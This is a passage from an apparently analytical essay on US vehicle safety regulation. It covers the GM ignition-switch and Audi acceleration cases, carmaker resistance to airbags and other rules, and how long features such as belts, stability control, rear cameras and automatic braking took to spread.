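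GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 but treated it as a customer satisfaction issue, as MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts. They thought drivers could still steer to the side of the road and did not realize that the airbags would fail too.

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, connected the ignition switch to the airbag failure while investigating a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls. He found the ignition in the accessory position and the airbags undeployed. He searched NHTSA's public complaints and found five about Cobalts that had stalled while moving, three of which mentioned a leg touching the key or ignition. He also found a GM bulletin to dealers about the switch. His February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and kept the airbags from inflating.

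GM had a copy that year and sent it to NHTSA in June. The inspector general found that two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither noted the link. A crash investigation that NHTSA had commissioned also suggested the link, but the agency's defect staff said they had not reviewed the final report.

In September 2007 a NHTSA screener proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, another GM car, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The agency rejected the proposal in November, partly because an airbag specialist had found that owners of similar cars complained about airbags at about the same rate. Staff also believed the airbags had not inflated because the drivers wore no belts and the cars had left the road. The screener was supposed to keep watching the problem but left the agency in 2008, and nobody took over.

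Between 2003 and the recall in February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the cars that GM eventually recalled. Many had nothing to do with the ignition switch, and some that did were hard to find. In 2003, a Saturn driver reported that the engine shut off when a knee hit the keys, and NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. GM put similar reports in different categories, including engine cooling and steering. In 2012, GM began submitting most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and the agency did not notice until after the recall.

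GM had also hidden the best clue from its own investigators. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one but kept the same part number. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that the accident data looked very different for newer cars, which puzzled investigators who thought the switch had not changed. Had they known, they could have treated the data as a before-and-after comparison, the method NHTSA uses to evaluate safety features. An expert working for a lawyer who was suing GM discovered the change in 2013 by comparing switches, and GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

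Valukas, a former federal prosecutor GM hired to investigate the delay, blamed a lack of urgency and the company's poor understanding of its own cars. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report a corporate defense and objected that it did not consider how GM handled early-warning reports that had revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004.

The first complaints had reached NHTSA more than ten years before the recall, and Young had explained the defect seven years before it. GM at first said it knew of only 13 deaths, according to Fortune (2015). The number of deaths remained unknown until the fund GM set up to compensate victims invited claims and checked each one. The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported, and GM paid a $900 million penalty for hiding the problem from regulators.

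### Audi: a real pattern with the wrong explanation

Complaints can also lead people to blame a defect that does not exist. In the mid-1980s, some Audi 5000 owners said that their cars leapt forward from a standstill and that the brakes did not stop them. This time the complaints were public almost from the start. In March 1986, New York's attorney general, the Center for Auto Safety and a new group called the Audi Victims Network presented the allegations at a press conference. NHTSA soon opened an investigation. That November, the television program *60 Minutes* interviewed a woman who said her Audi had suddenly accelerated and killed her son.

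NHTSA had Audi recall the cars in December, before anyone had found a cause. The agency eventually concluded that drivers had probably pressed the gas pedal instead of the brake, as a Canadian government investigation had already found. NHTSA closed the case in June 1989, more than three years after the press conference. By then Audi's annual US sales had fallen from 74,000 to 23,000, according to *Trapped Inside the Safety Belt*, a Reason magazine article that is hostile to safety campaigners and relies heavily on Audi's spokesman.

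The complaints were still evidence of real crashes. Owners could reliably report that their cars had shot forward, but drivers who pressed the gas believing it was the brake could not report their mistake. Audi's remedy was a lock that kept the transmission in park until the driver pressed the brake. The lock was also a sensible precaution against drivers' mistakes, so NHTSA's early recall may have done some good even though the theory behind the public alarm was wrong.

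### Why deaths were easier to track than defects

FARS works well because a death on a public road is easy to define and hard to overlook, and state laws require somebody to report it. A stalled engine is much easier to dismiss. Carmakers must also file early-warning reports, but NHTSA let them decide how to describe most problems. NHTSA staff told the inspector general that some carmakers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire.

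A legal duty to report also does little unless someone checks that companies comply. NHTSA had the power to inspect makers' records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". One carmaker admitted in 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. A recreational vehicle maker failed to submit required reports for about ten years, and NHTSA had known about the problem since 2004.

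Exposure is also harder to measure for defects. Miles driven work well for the national death rate, but the risk from a Firestone tire depended on its age and the vehicle it was fitted to. For the Cobalt, NHTSA divided complaints by the number of cars, a rate that depends on how often owners complain as well as how often something fails. The specialist's finding that the Cobalt's complaint rate was about the same as that of similar cars was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

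Several of the people who spotted these patterns early did not work for the makers. Boyden worked for an insurer that had to pay for the crashes, and Young worked for the police. A team at Indiana University also connected the Cobalt's switch to its airbags in 2007. That year John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's legal defense team, began tracking the airbag failures and came to suspect the ignition, according to MPR News, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Young made the connection partly because complaints to NHTSA were public. Outsiders had less information about tires. Ditlow told the House that his group used to phone owners who had complained and ask for their tires' identification numbers, but that NHTSA now kept the necessary details confidential.

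NHTSA was also independent of the carmakers, but it lacked the staff and training to use the data it had. In 2015 it had 13 people looking for defects in all the vehicles on American roads. Three of those assigned to airbag problems had no training in airbags. The inspector general found further problems in the defects office in 2018, but Canis reported in 2021 that NHTSA appeared to have carried out the recommended reforms.

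## Why carmakers and drivers resisted safety measures

By the mid-1950s, researchers knew which parts of a car injured people in crashes and roughly how to make them safer. American carmakers adopted some remedies on their own but fought attempts to require others. Their longest fight, over airbags, lasted about twenty years. Drivers also resisted, and in 1974 their complaints led Congress to ban a seat-belt device that its supporters expected to save 10,000 lives a year.

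### Blaming people instead of cars

In the early 1900s, American judges generally held that pedestrians belonged in the street and that anyone driving a heavy vehicle there was responsible for not hitting them. The car industry worked to reverse this, as the historian Peter Norton explains in Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident*. In 1923 carmakers helped defeat a proposed Cincinnati law that would have required every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. The industry also used the word "jaywalking" to mock people who walked in the street. In the 1920s the American Automobile Association became the leading supplier of safety lessons to schools, which taught children to stay out of the road.

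Police, driving teachers and safety associations blamed drivers for almost every crash and assumed that carmakers already made cars as safe as they could, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbags by a former insurance executive who favored them.

Drivers cause most crashes. Mashaw and Harfst report that a federal survey published in 2008 traced only 2.4 percent of them to the condition of the vehicle. But a crash and the injuries in it often have different causes. The public health doctors William Haddon and James Goddard called a person's impact with the car the "second collision". A driver may cause a crash by looking away from the road, but the carmaker decides whether the steering column will give way when the driver hits it. In 1941 the writer Arthur Stevens argued that it would be easier to teach top car executives to fix their designs than to teach the public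 to drive safely.

Carmakers also had commercial reasons to do little about safety. Buyers could judge a car's looks and acceleration, but they couldn't tell which of two models would better protect them in a crash. A company that spent more on hidden safety features had to raise its prices or accept lower profits, while its rivals could spend the same money on styling. In 1955 C. Hunter Sheldon, a doctor writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, argued that no carmaker could carry out a complete safety program alone. He proposed a national body to keep unsafe designs off the market, which would have removed the disadvantage of improving safety before competitors did.

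### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Many in the car industry concluded that safety didn't sell, and their best-known evidence was Ford's experience with its 1956 models. Ford gave these cars a deep-dish steering wheel and stronger door latches, offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options, and made safety the theme of that year's advertising. It also invited leading crash researchers, including Hugh DeHaven, to a public forum. A Ford survey found that 60 percent of the public had heard and understood the message, and customers ordered far more seat belts than the company had planned for. But Chevrolet, General Motors' competing brand, sold many more cars than Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched its advertising to other themes.

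The sales figures only weakly support that conclusion. Chevrolet had outsold Ford in 1955 too, and the whole American market shrank in 1956 after a record year. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign, and some of its executives thought it would have sold even fewer. Seat belt orders are better evidence of what buyers wanted, because customers had to pay extra for the belts. Many evidently wanted safety equipment, even if it didn't decide which brand they chose.

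In 1966 a Senate committee said it could not judge whether safety helped sell cars, but found that carmakers had spent too little on safety engineering because they were convinced it didn't.

### How the 1966 Act passed

State governments showed that legal pressure could work. After New York passed a seat belt law, the major carmakers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have anchor points for front lap belts. They soon agreed to make the belts themselves standard from January 1964.

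Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings in 1965. The car workers' union offered to support the industry's campaign for a tax cut if carmakers spent part of the savings on safety devices, but the carmakers refused. On national television, Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's leaders how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They answered $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. GM later said the correct figure for research was $193 million.

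Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped Ribicoff's staff prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* late that year. The book attacked GM's Corvair and accused the industry of neglecting the second collision. GM hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial interest in the many lawsuits over the Corvair. The detectives also investigated his personal life, politics and attitude toward Jews. When this became public, GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee.

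The scandal weakened the carmakers, who had proposed to write voluntary standards together, with an exemption from antitrust law. They soon accepted federal standards and bargained over the details. Both houses of Congress voted down criminal penalties for violations and then passed the Act unanimously. The Act was stronger than President Johnson's original bill, which would have let the government set standards only if it found, after two years, that existing ones were inadequate. Johnson signed the Act on September 9, 1966.

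Despite the unanimous vote, most Americans still wanted the industry to have a role in setting safety standards. In a Gallup poll that April, 55 percent said the government and carmakers should set them together, 29 percent preferred the industry alone and 12 percent preferred the government alone.

### Resistance in the courts and inside the agency

The Act required safety standards to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, and let companies challenge a standard in court before trying to comply with it. By Mashaw and Harfst's count, NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978.

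Judges often demanded evidence from real use that the required equipment would work. For technology-forcing rules, this demand was circular:

1. Carmakers would not install a new device in many cars unless a rule required it.
2. Until many cars had the device, nobody could collect evidence from real use.
3. Without that evidence, a court could strike down the rule.

Laboratory results or a limited trial could break the circle, but only if judges accepted them or carmakers agreed to take part.

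Litigation also used up the agency's time. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety told Congress that an industry executive had said carmakers fought even minor rules to keep the agency too busy to reach the major ones. The story is secondhand and comes from an opponent of the industry, but it would explain why companies opposed so many rules that cost them little.

NHTSA's own leaders could also block a rule. Raymond Peck, a former coal industry lobbyist, ran the agency from 1981 to 1983. An engineer there recalled that Peck kept sending back a proposal for child-resistant hooks in rear seats, which were estimated to cost one dollar per car, and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. The engineer believed that Peck opposed the rule but did not want to say so on the record. Courts rarely force an agency to act, so the rule's supporters had little hope of overcoming this kind of delay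 by suing.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese doubts that judges did as much damage as Mashaw and Harfst believe. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), he counted 23 court decisions on car-safety rules since 1967 and found that NHTSA won outright in 61 percent. If the two counts include the same early cases, NHTSA won ten of the next thirteen. Mashaw and Harfst respond that carmakers had little reason to sue over the agency's less demanding later rules.

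Coglianese also found that NHTSA issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, after losing three cases in 1972. New proposals dropped sharply only after the public revolt of 1974. These figures count a small amendment the same as a major standard, so they don't show whether the agency had become less ambitious. But the timing suggests that angry drivers did at least as much as judges to weaken it.

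### The airbag dispute

Most Americans did not wear the seat belts that the first federal standards required in cars. Haddon, the first head of NHTSA's predecessor, preferred passive protection, devices that work without any action by the occupant. John Hetrick had patented a car airbag in 1953, but nobody had yet perfected one.

In July 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require airbags, or something equally protective, by January 1, 1972. At a public meeting that August, the large American carmakers supported the idea but listed serious problems. In a GM test, a dummy of a six-year-old had been leaning against the instrument panel when the airbag threw it back with lethal force. Ford's tests that year also showed that a child standing close to the bag might die. A government expert responded to fears about injuries by saying that the worst injury in 40 tests with human volunteers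 had been a bloody nose, but this did not settle how dangerous airbags were to children. In May 1970 the agency moved its deadline to 1973 and called any avoidable delay "unconscionable".

Ford wanted an alternative, and its executive Lee Iacocca favored an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people in front had fastened their seat belts. NHTSA opposed the idea, but after Ford officials met President Nixon in 1971, the agency added it as an option. Its February 1972 rule let carmakers use interlocks from August 1973 and required passive protection for everyone in the front seats from August 1975.

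Chrysler, Ford, American Motors and others challenged the rule in court. Later in 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that NHTSA could require passive protection but ruled that its description of the crash-test dummy was not objective. Two laboratories could follow it and build dummies that behaved differently, so the same car might pass at one and fail at the other. NHTSA produced better specifications in about nine months. The interlock option didn't depend on the dummy, so it remained in force, and most carmakers chose it for their 1974 models.

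Drivers hated the interlock and complained to Congress in large numbers. In October 1974 Congress banned any requirement for it, along with seat-belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive protection. The interlock turned the public against NHTSA, although Ford had promoted the device and the agency had not wanted it.

In June 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman reopened the question of passive protection. He concluded that it was technically and economically feasible but that the public would resist it. In December he suspended the requirement and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win people over. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive protection in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all new cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that this would prevent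 about 12,000 deaths a year.

This time carmakers found a cheap way to comply. The rule allowed automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the occupant, and NHTSA had approved a detachable version at a manufacturer's request. The agency had expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and people could easily disconnect most of these belts permanently.

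The Reagan administration had promised relief to the struggling car industry. In October 1981 NHTSA canceled the rule, arguing that detachable belts might do too little good to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

State Farm and other insurers sued. In June 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the cancellation arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. If carmakers had chosen an ineffective belt, the agency could have banned that belt and kept the rule. The majority wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost. But four justices thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. In a passage quoted by Pierce (2026), they argued that a change of administration was a reasonable ground for reconsidering a rule.

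The ruling forced NHTSA to reconsider but did not require airbags. In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a compromise. Carmakers had to phase in airbags or automatic belts from September 1986, but Dole would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed strong enough seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers therefore funded campaigns for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the requirement for airbags or automatic belts stayed in place.

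By 1990 all of Chrysler's cars and half of Ford's had driver airbags (Tedlow and Hundt, *Cars and Carnage*, 1992). In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. The deadline for cars came 28 years after the first proposal.

The danger GM and Ford had found in 1969 remained. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children or small adults sitting close to the bag, and most wore no belt or wore it incorrectly. NHTSA's own test contributed to this danger because it used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles per hour, and stopping such a heavy body required a forceful airbag.

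The agency allowed weaker airbags from 1997 and later required designs that adjusted or switched off for small occupants. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat. Going by Kahane's estimate, airbags saved well over a hundred people for each one they killed.

### What changed carmakers' behavior

Lawsuits gave each company a reason to improve its cars even if its rivals did nothing. Until the late 1960s, some courts held that carmakers didn't have to design for crashes, because crashing was not a car's intended use. In 1968 a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in a case against GM over a Corvair's steering column. It ruled that crashes were foreseeable, so carmakers had to take reasonable care to limit injuries. Many other courts then adopted the same rule.

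Liability could also discourage safety improvements. In 1969 Chrysler cited it as a reason to be cautious about airbags. Tedlow and Hundt write that liability improved safety but also led companies to abandon research and withhold products. Meeting a federal standard sometimes protected a carmaker in court. In 1986 a Florida court overturned $3 million in punitive damages over a fatal fire in a Plymouth because the car met NHTSA's limit on fuel leaks.

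Crash-test ratings gave buyers a way to compare the safety of cars. NHTSA began publishing its test results in 1979 and introduced star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a harder frontal test in 1995. In 2012 it introduced another, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven cars tested this way were rated good or acceptable, and carmakers began redesigning their cars to do better.

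Some carmakers improved only what the institute measured. The new test covered only the driver's side, so in 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one did as well on that side. The ratings helped buyers compare the safety of cars, but carmakers could also work out which safety improvements would not show up in them.

Belt laws raised belt use from about 14 percent in the early 1980s to about half by 1990. Customers also came to prefer airbags to automatic belts because they believed airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s driver airbags helped to sell cars. Albaum notes that airbags spread through customer demand in Canada, Australia and much of Europe after good experience with them in the United States. Mashaw and Harfst caution that very little is known about how this market for safety arose. But carmakers did not discover that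 airbags sold until Dole's rule had pushed them to offer some form of passive protection, so regulation probably helped create the demand.

### Did resistance stop bad rules?

Some of the rules that carmakers resisted were flawed. If NHTSA had kept its first airbag deadline, carmakers would have installed airbags by 1972, before anyone had solved the danger they posed to children and at a time when few people wore seat belts. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement for antilock brakes on heavy trucks. Trucks with the new brakes were already in use and some of the systems had failed, so the demand for real-world evidence was not circular in that case. NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until 1995.

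NHTSA also overestimated what passive protection would achieve. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved fewer lives in total through 2012 than the agency predicted in 1977 that passive protection would save in four years. One reason is that more people now wear seat belts, and an airbag adds less protection for someone who is belted. Those who wanted belt laws instead of airbags were right that belts would save many more lives.

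But the resistance did a poor job of separating good rules from bad ones. It delayed airbags and helped put the interlock, which the public would not accept, into millions of cars. The carmakers won their 1972 case over the description of a test dummy rather than the danger to children. When NHTSA canceled the passive protection rule in 1981, it still considered airbag technology sound. The delay also produced little experience with airbags, because carmakers sold so few. GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s before it stopped offering them.

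Tedlow and Hundt report that Mashaw and Harfst came to see Coleman's canceled trial as a missed opportunity, because it would have familiarized the public with airbags, helped engineers solve problems and reduced the industry's opposition. The trial would also have supplied the real-world evidence that courts wanted. But it might have missed the danger to children, because airbag deaths were so rare that half a million cars could easily have gone a year or more without a child being killed. Carmakers had already found that danger in the laboratory in 1969, but it remained when they began selling airbags by the million.

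## The delay between a known remedy and its general use

Resistance from carmakers explains only part of the time airbags took to reach most Americans. John Hetrick patented an airbag in 1953, and GM first sold cars with airbags twenty years later. By the time federal law had put them in every new car, tens of millions of older cars still lacked them. Any safety feature can be delayed at four stages: from invention to first sale, from first sale to a binding rule, from the rule until all new cars have the feature, and from then until most cars on the road have it.

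| Remedy | Invented | First sold | Binding US rule | All new vehicles | 95% of vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts | Late 1950s | 1959 | 1968 | 1974 | About 1990 |
| Airbags | 1953 | 1973 | 1991 | 1998 | Late 2010s |
| Stability control | Early 1990s | 1995 | 2007 | 2011 | 2032 |
| Rear-view cameras | 1956 | 1991 | 2014 | 2018 | 2039 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 1990s | 2003 | 2024 | 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA gets its way | 2045 |

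The invention dates are approximate, and the camera's date is that of a Buick show car. Belts, cameras and emergency braking first went on sale outside the United States. The 1968 standard required belts, but three-point belts became compulsory only in 1974. In the last column, the dates for belts and airbags are rough estimates based on how long Americans keep their cars. The other three are forecasts by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organization of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

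Once a rule existed, the first four features reached all new vehicles within four to seven years. Getting from first sale to the rule took much longer, 9 to 23 years, and old vehicles take roughly another 15 to 20 years to leave the road.

Some of the wait for a rule is useful, because regulators can learn from the first cars that have a feature. But NHTSA is also slow when Congress has already made the decision. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules. By 2022 NHTSA had finished six, all late. Its staff shrank from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

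### Seat belts: in the car but not in use

The table counts installed belts, whether or not people wore them, which makes belts look like the quickest success of the five. NHTSA could require carmakers to install belts, but only the states could require people to wear them, and no state did so for sixteen years after the federal standard took effect.

Kahane estimates that safety equipment of all kinds saved 816 lives in 1968 and 4,040 in 1978, as cars built to the first federal standards replaced older ones. In 1983 the equipment saved only 4,248 lives, although more cars had it, because a decline in belt use cancelled out most of the benefit of newer cars.

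New York passed the first state belt-use law in 1984, and many other states soon followed. The number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, an increase that required no new invention. Canis reports that the number saved by belts alone rose from about 800 a year to 6,000 after many states let police ticket people for not wearing them.

Many people died because these laws came late. Safety equipment prevented 13.6 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people in vehicles in 1984, and 24.7 percent in 1988. At the 1988 rate, about 3,900 more people would have survived in 1984 alone. Newer cars accounted for a small part of the improvement, but most of those people already had a seat belt available.

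Seat belt use had reached 86 percent by 2012. Vehicle safety equipment saved 27,621 lives that year, 15,485 of them through seat belts. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults.

Airbags and stability control start to work as soon as somebody buys the car. Seat belts work only when drivers and passengers buckle them, so the correction also depended on people who did not design, sell or regulate cars.

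### Stability control: the fast case

NHTSA completed its standard for stability control in record time, according to Mashaw and Harfst. Congress ordered the standard in 2005. NHTSA proposed it in September 2006 and issued the final rule seven months later, in April 2007. The rule required stability control in 55 percent of each maker's 2009 models, 75 percent of 2010 models, 95 percent of 2011 models and all 2012 models, with exceptions for some small manufacturers.

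The expected benefits were large for the price. NHTSA estimated that stability control in all light vehicles would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year, and that meeting the standard would add an average of $58 to the cost of a vehicle. Later experience supports the forecast. Kahane credits stability control with saving 1,362 lives in 2012, when, according to Canis, 22 percent of light vehicles had it. Scaling this to every vehicle gives about 6,200 lives a year. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the vehicles that had it were newer and probably driven more than average.

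Mashaw and Harfst argue, however, that NHTSA's stability control rule achieved little. Carmakers had already put the technology in 29 percent of their 2006 models and planned to have it in 71 percent by 2011. NHTSA took its definition of stability control from an engineering society's report and based its test on systems already in use, and 98 percent of those systems passed.

NHTSA estimated that its stability control rule would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year, apparently counting only the lives saved by raising the share of new vehicles with the technology from 71 to 100 percent. Mashaw and Harfst raise their usual objection that carmakers would not have stopped at 71 percent. Ford had already announced that it would go to 100 percent, and a maker that left out a cheap feature most of its rivals offered would have risked lawsuits. Mashaw and Harfst infer from the trend that the industry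 would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without the rule, but they can't be certain because NHTSA treats the makers' production plans as trade secrets.

If they are right, the rule still saved lives, but once, not every year. When every vehicle on the road has a feature, the lives it saves in one year roughly equal the lives that one year's new vehicles will save before they are scrapped. The benefit of an earlier deadline can therefore be estimated by counting the extra vehicles that got the feature:

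1. For 2011 models, the rule required 95 percent and carmakers had planned 71, a gain of 24 points.
2. Suppose that without the rule the share would have risen evenly to 100 percent in 2015. The gains for 2012, 2013 and 2014 would then be about 22, 15 and 7 points.
3. Together these come to about 68 percent of one year's new vehicles, which would save roughly 3,600 to 6,500 lives over their time on the road.

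If carmakers would have reached 100 percent in 2012 without the rule, only the first gain counts, and the total falls to between 1,300 and 2,300. This leaves out any gain in 2009 and 2010. Even on Mashaw and Harfst's assumptions, a rule that mostly copied what the industry was already doing probably saved more than a thousand people. But by NHTSA's method, the rule would save about that many every year indefinitely.

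### How long old cars stay on the road

Stability control has been in all new light vehicles since the 2012 models, but many Americans still drive cars without it. According to Canis, the average light vehicle was 8.9 years old in 2000 and 11.8 years old in 2019. Because cars last longer than they used to, new safety features spread more slowly.

In a simple model, longer-lasting cars have added about five years to the delay since 2000. Suppose there are equal numbers of vehicles of every age up to some maximum. With an average age of 11.8 years, the oldest would be almost 24. A feature that went from no new vehicles to all of them overnight would take about 12 years to reach half the vehicles on the road and 22 years to reach 95 percent. At the average vehicle age in 2000, it would reach 95 percent in 17 years.

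The insurers' forecasts, which use data on actual vehicles, are close to this. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* predicts that stability control will be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles in 2032, about twenty years after it became compulsory. "Available" includes vehicles on which it was only an option, so the share actually fitted with it will probably reach 95 percent somewhat later. Automotive Fleet reports that the institute's forecast for rear-view cameras is 2039, also about twenty years after the deadline for new vehicles.

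The delay is even longer when counted from a feature's first appearance. In an earlier forecast, also reported by Automotive Fleet, the institute expected stability control to take 34 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles, and side airbags and antilock brakes to take 31. Stability control had taken 16 years to reach a quarter of vehicles. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) explains that new features tend to start on a few luxury models. They therefore have little effect on total crashes for years.

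A mandate can only bring forward the date when all new cars have a feature; it cannot make people replace their old cars sooner. Insurance researchers estimated that a mandate can save six years for some features, which is worthwhile but less than a fifth of the 34 years that the institute expected stability control to need. AI developers who run a model on their own servers can avoid most of the wait for old versions to be replaced, because they can change the model for all users at once.

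Counting vehicles somewhat overstates the delay, because people drive new cars more than old ones. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) that cameras on 2018 models would deliver about two thirds of their lifetime benefit by 2028. But it did not expect the camera rule to reach its full annual benefit until about 2054. Drivers of the oldest cars, and pedestrians near those cars, are the last to benefit from a safety feature.

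### Rear-view cameras: seven years from law to rule

NHTSA took much longer to require rearview cameras than stability control, although Congress had ordered both rules. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, named after a toddler who died when a car backed over him, required the agency to improve drivers' view of what was behind them. Backover accidents involving light vehicles killed about 210 people a year. Children under five accounted for 31 percent of backover deaths and people aged 70 or older for 26 percent.

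The law called for a final rule by February 2011. NHTSA first proposed that all new vehicles comply by September 2014, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary. But the Secretary of Transportation was allowed to extend the rule's deadline and did so repeatedly, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Punts Again On Requiring Rearview Cameras* recounts. The consumer group Public Citizen blamed the White House budget office, which it said had refused to approve the rule after carmakers argued against it there. The carmakers said that cameras were not worth their cost and that ordinary cars, unlike SUVs, did not need them. NHTSA issued the rule in April 2014 and required full compliance by May 2018, more than three and a half years later than it had first proposed.

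NHTSA's own estimates supported the carmakers' objection about cost. The agency predicted that cameras would prevent 28 to 33 percent of these accidents and eventually save 58 to 69 lives a year. But it expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule, so it attributed only 13 to 15 of those saved lives to the rule. It estimated that cameras for the remaining vehicles would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and bring benefits worth $265 million to $396 million.

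This accounting is more cautious than the one for stability control, but it may understate the rule's effect. Carmakers had known since 2007 that a requirement was coming, and some may have installed cameras early because of it. NHTSA could not separate these early installations from ordinary demand, so it made a second estimate in which market demand alone would have put cameras in only 59 percent of new vehicles. A long delay before a rule takes effect makes its influence harder to measure, because more of the change happens before the deadline.

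Cameras also worked about twice as well as NHTSA had predicted. A recent evaluation by the agency found that they prevent 65.2 percent of accidents in which a vehicle backs over a pedestrian, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026). If the improvement over the prediction applies equally to deaths and injuries, the rule's benefits would roughly match or exceed its costs. This evidence would have strengthened the case for the rule, but it became available twelve years after NHTSA issued it.

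*Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths* describes a study led by the surgeon Natalie Drucker, which found an even larger change among children. Publicly reported deaths fell by 78 percent, and the proportion of injuries classed as severe fell by almost half. Cameras probably do not explain the whole fall in deaths. If half the vehicles on the road had a camera that prevented 65 percent of backover accidents, the total would drop by only about a third. Greater awareness among parents may have helped, and counts of publicly reported deaths can miss cases.

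### Emergency braking: a promise instead of a rule

Carmakers can also agree among themselves to install a feature without waiting for a rule. NHTSA came to favor this approach. It wrote in 2007 that voluntary efforts let makers advance safety "more quickly than through the regulatory process", and later claimed that such agreements could be three to four years faster than rules.

In December 2003, carmakers agreed that half their vehicles would meet new criteria for side-impact protection by September 2007 and all of them by September 2009. NHTSA proposed its own rule six months later but did not finish it until September 2007. The carmakers' agreement covered only head injuries to the driver, while the rule also covered the front passenger and forces on the chest and abdomen. Carmakers later obtained an extra year to begin complying with the rule and another to finish.

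Automatic emergency braking is a better test because the final deadline in the carmakers' agreement to install it has passed. The system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 NHTSA and IIHS persuaded 20 carmakers to put it in at least 95 percent of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and in the same share of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 kept the promise.

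The promise was easy to meet. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. It did not have to prevent the crash or detect pedestrians. Many current systems do much more, partly because carmakers wanted good ratings on the pedestrian test that IIHS introduced in 2019 and the harder vehicle-to-vehicle test it introduced in 2024.

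The federal rule, Standard 127, is far more demanding. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, and NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

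Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, got minor changes, and sued in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold a month later while the new administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency makes the change final.

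On dates alone, the agreement did even better than NHTSA had claimed, with basic emergency braking in nearly all lighter new vehicles by 2023, at least six years before the standard's deadline. But the agreement and the standard required very different things, so the dates don't show that a promise is faster than a rule. NHTSA could have written a modest rule in 2016, as it had for stability control, which went from proposal to all new vehicles in five years. The same schedule would have made basic emergency braking compulsory by 2021, two years before the carmakers' target. It might have taken longer, since emergency braking was probably less common in 2016 than stability control had been in 2006.

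A promise also protects buyers less if a carmaker breaks it because, as Mashaw and Harfst note, nobody can enforce such agreements in court. This one let makers leave automatic brakes off up to 5 percent of their vehicles, and it accepted their own word that the timing of driver alerts met NHTSA's requirements. The agreement worked well for spreading a basic version of a technology that carmakers already wanted to sell, but it did not commit them to solving the harder problems of high speeds, darkness and pedestrians.

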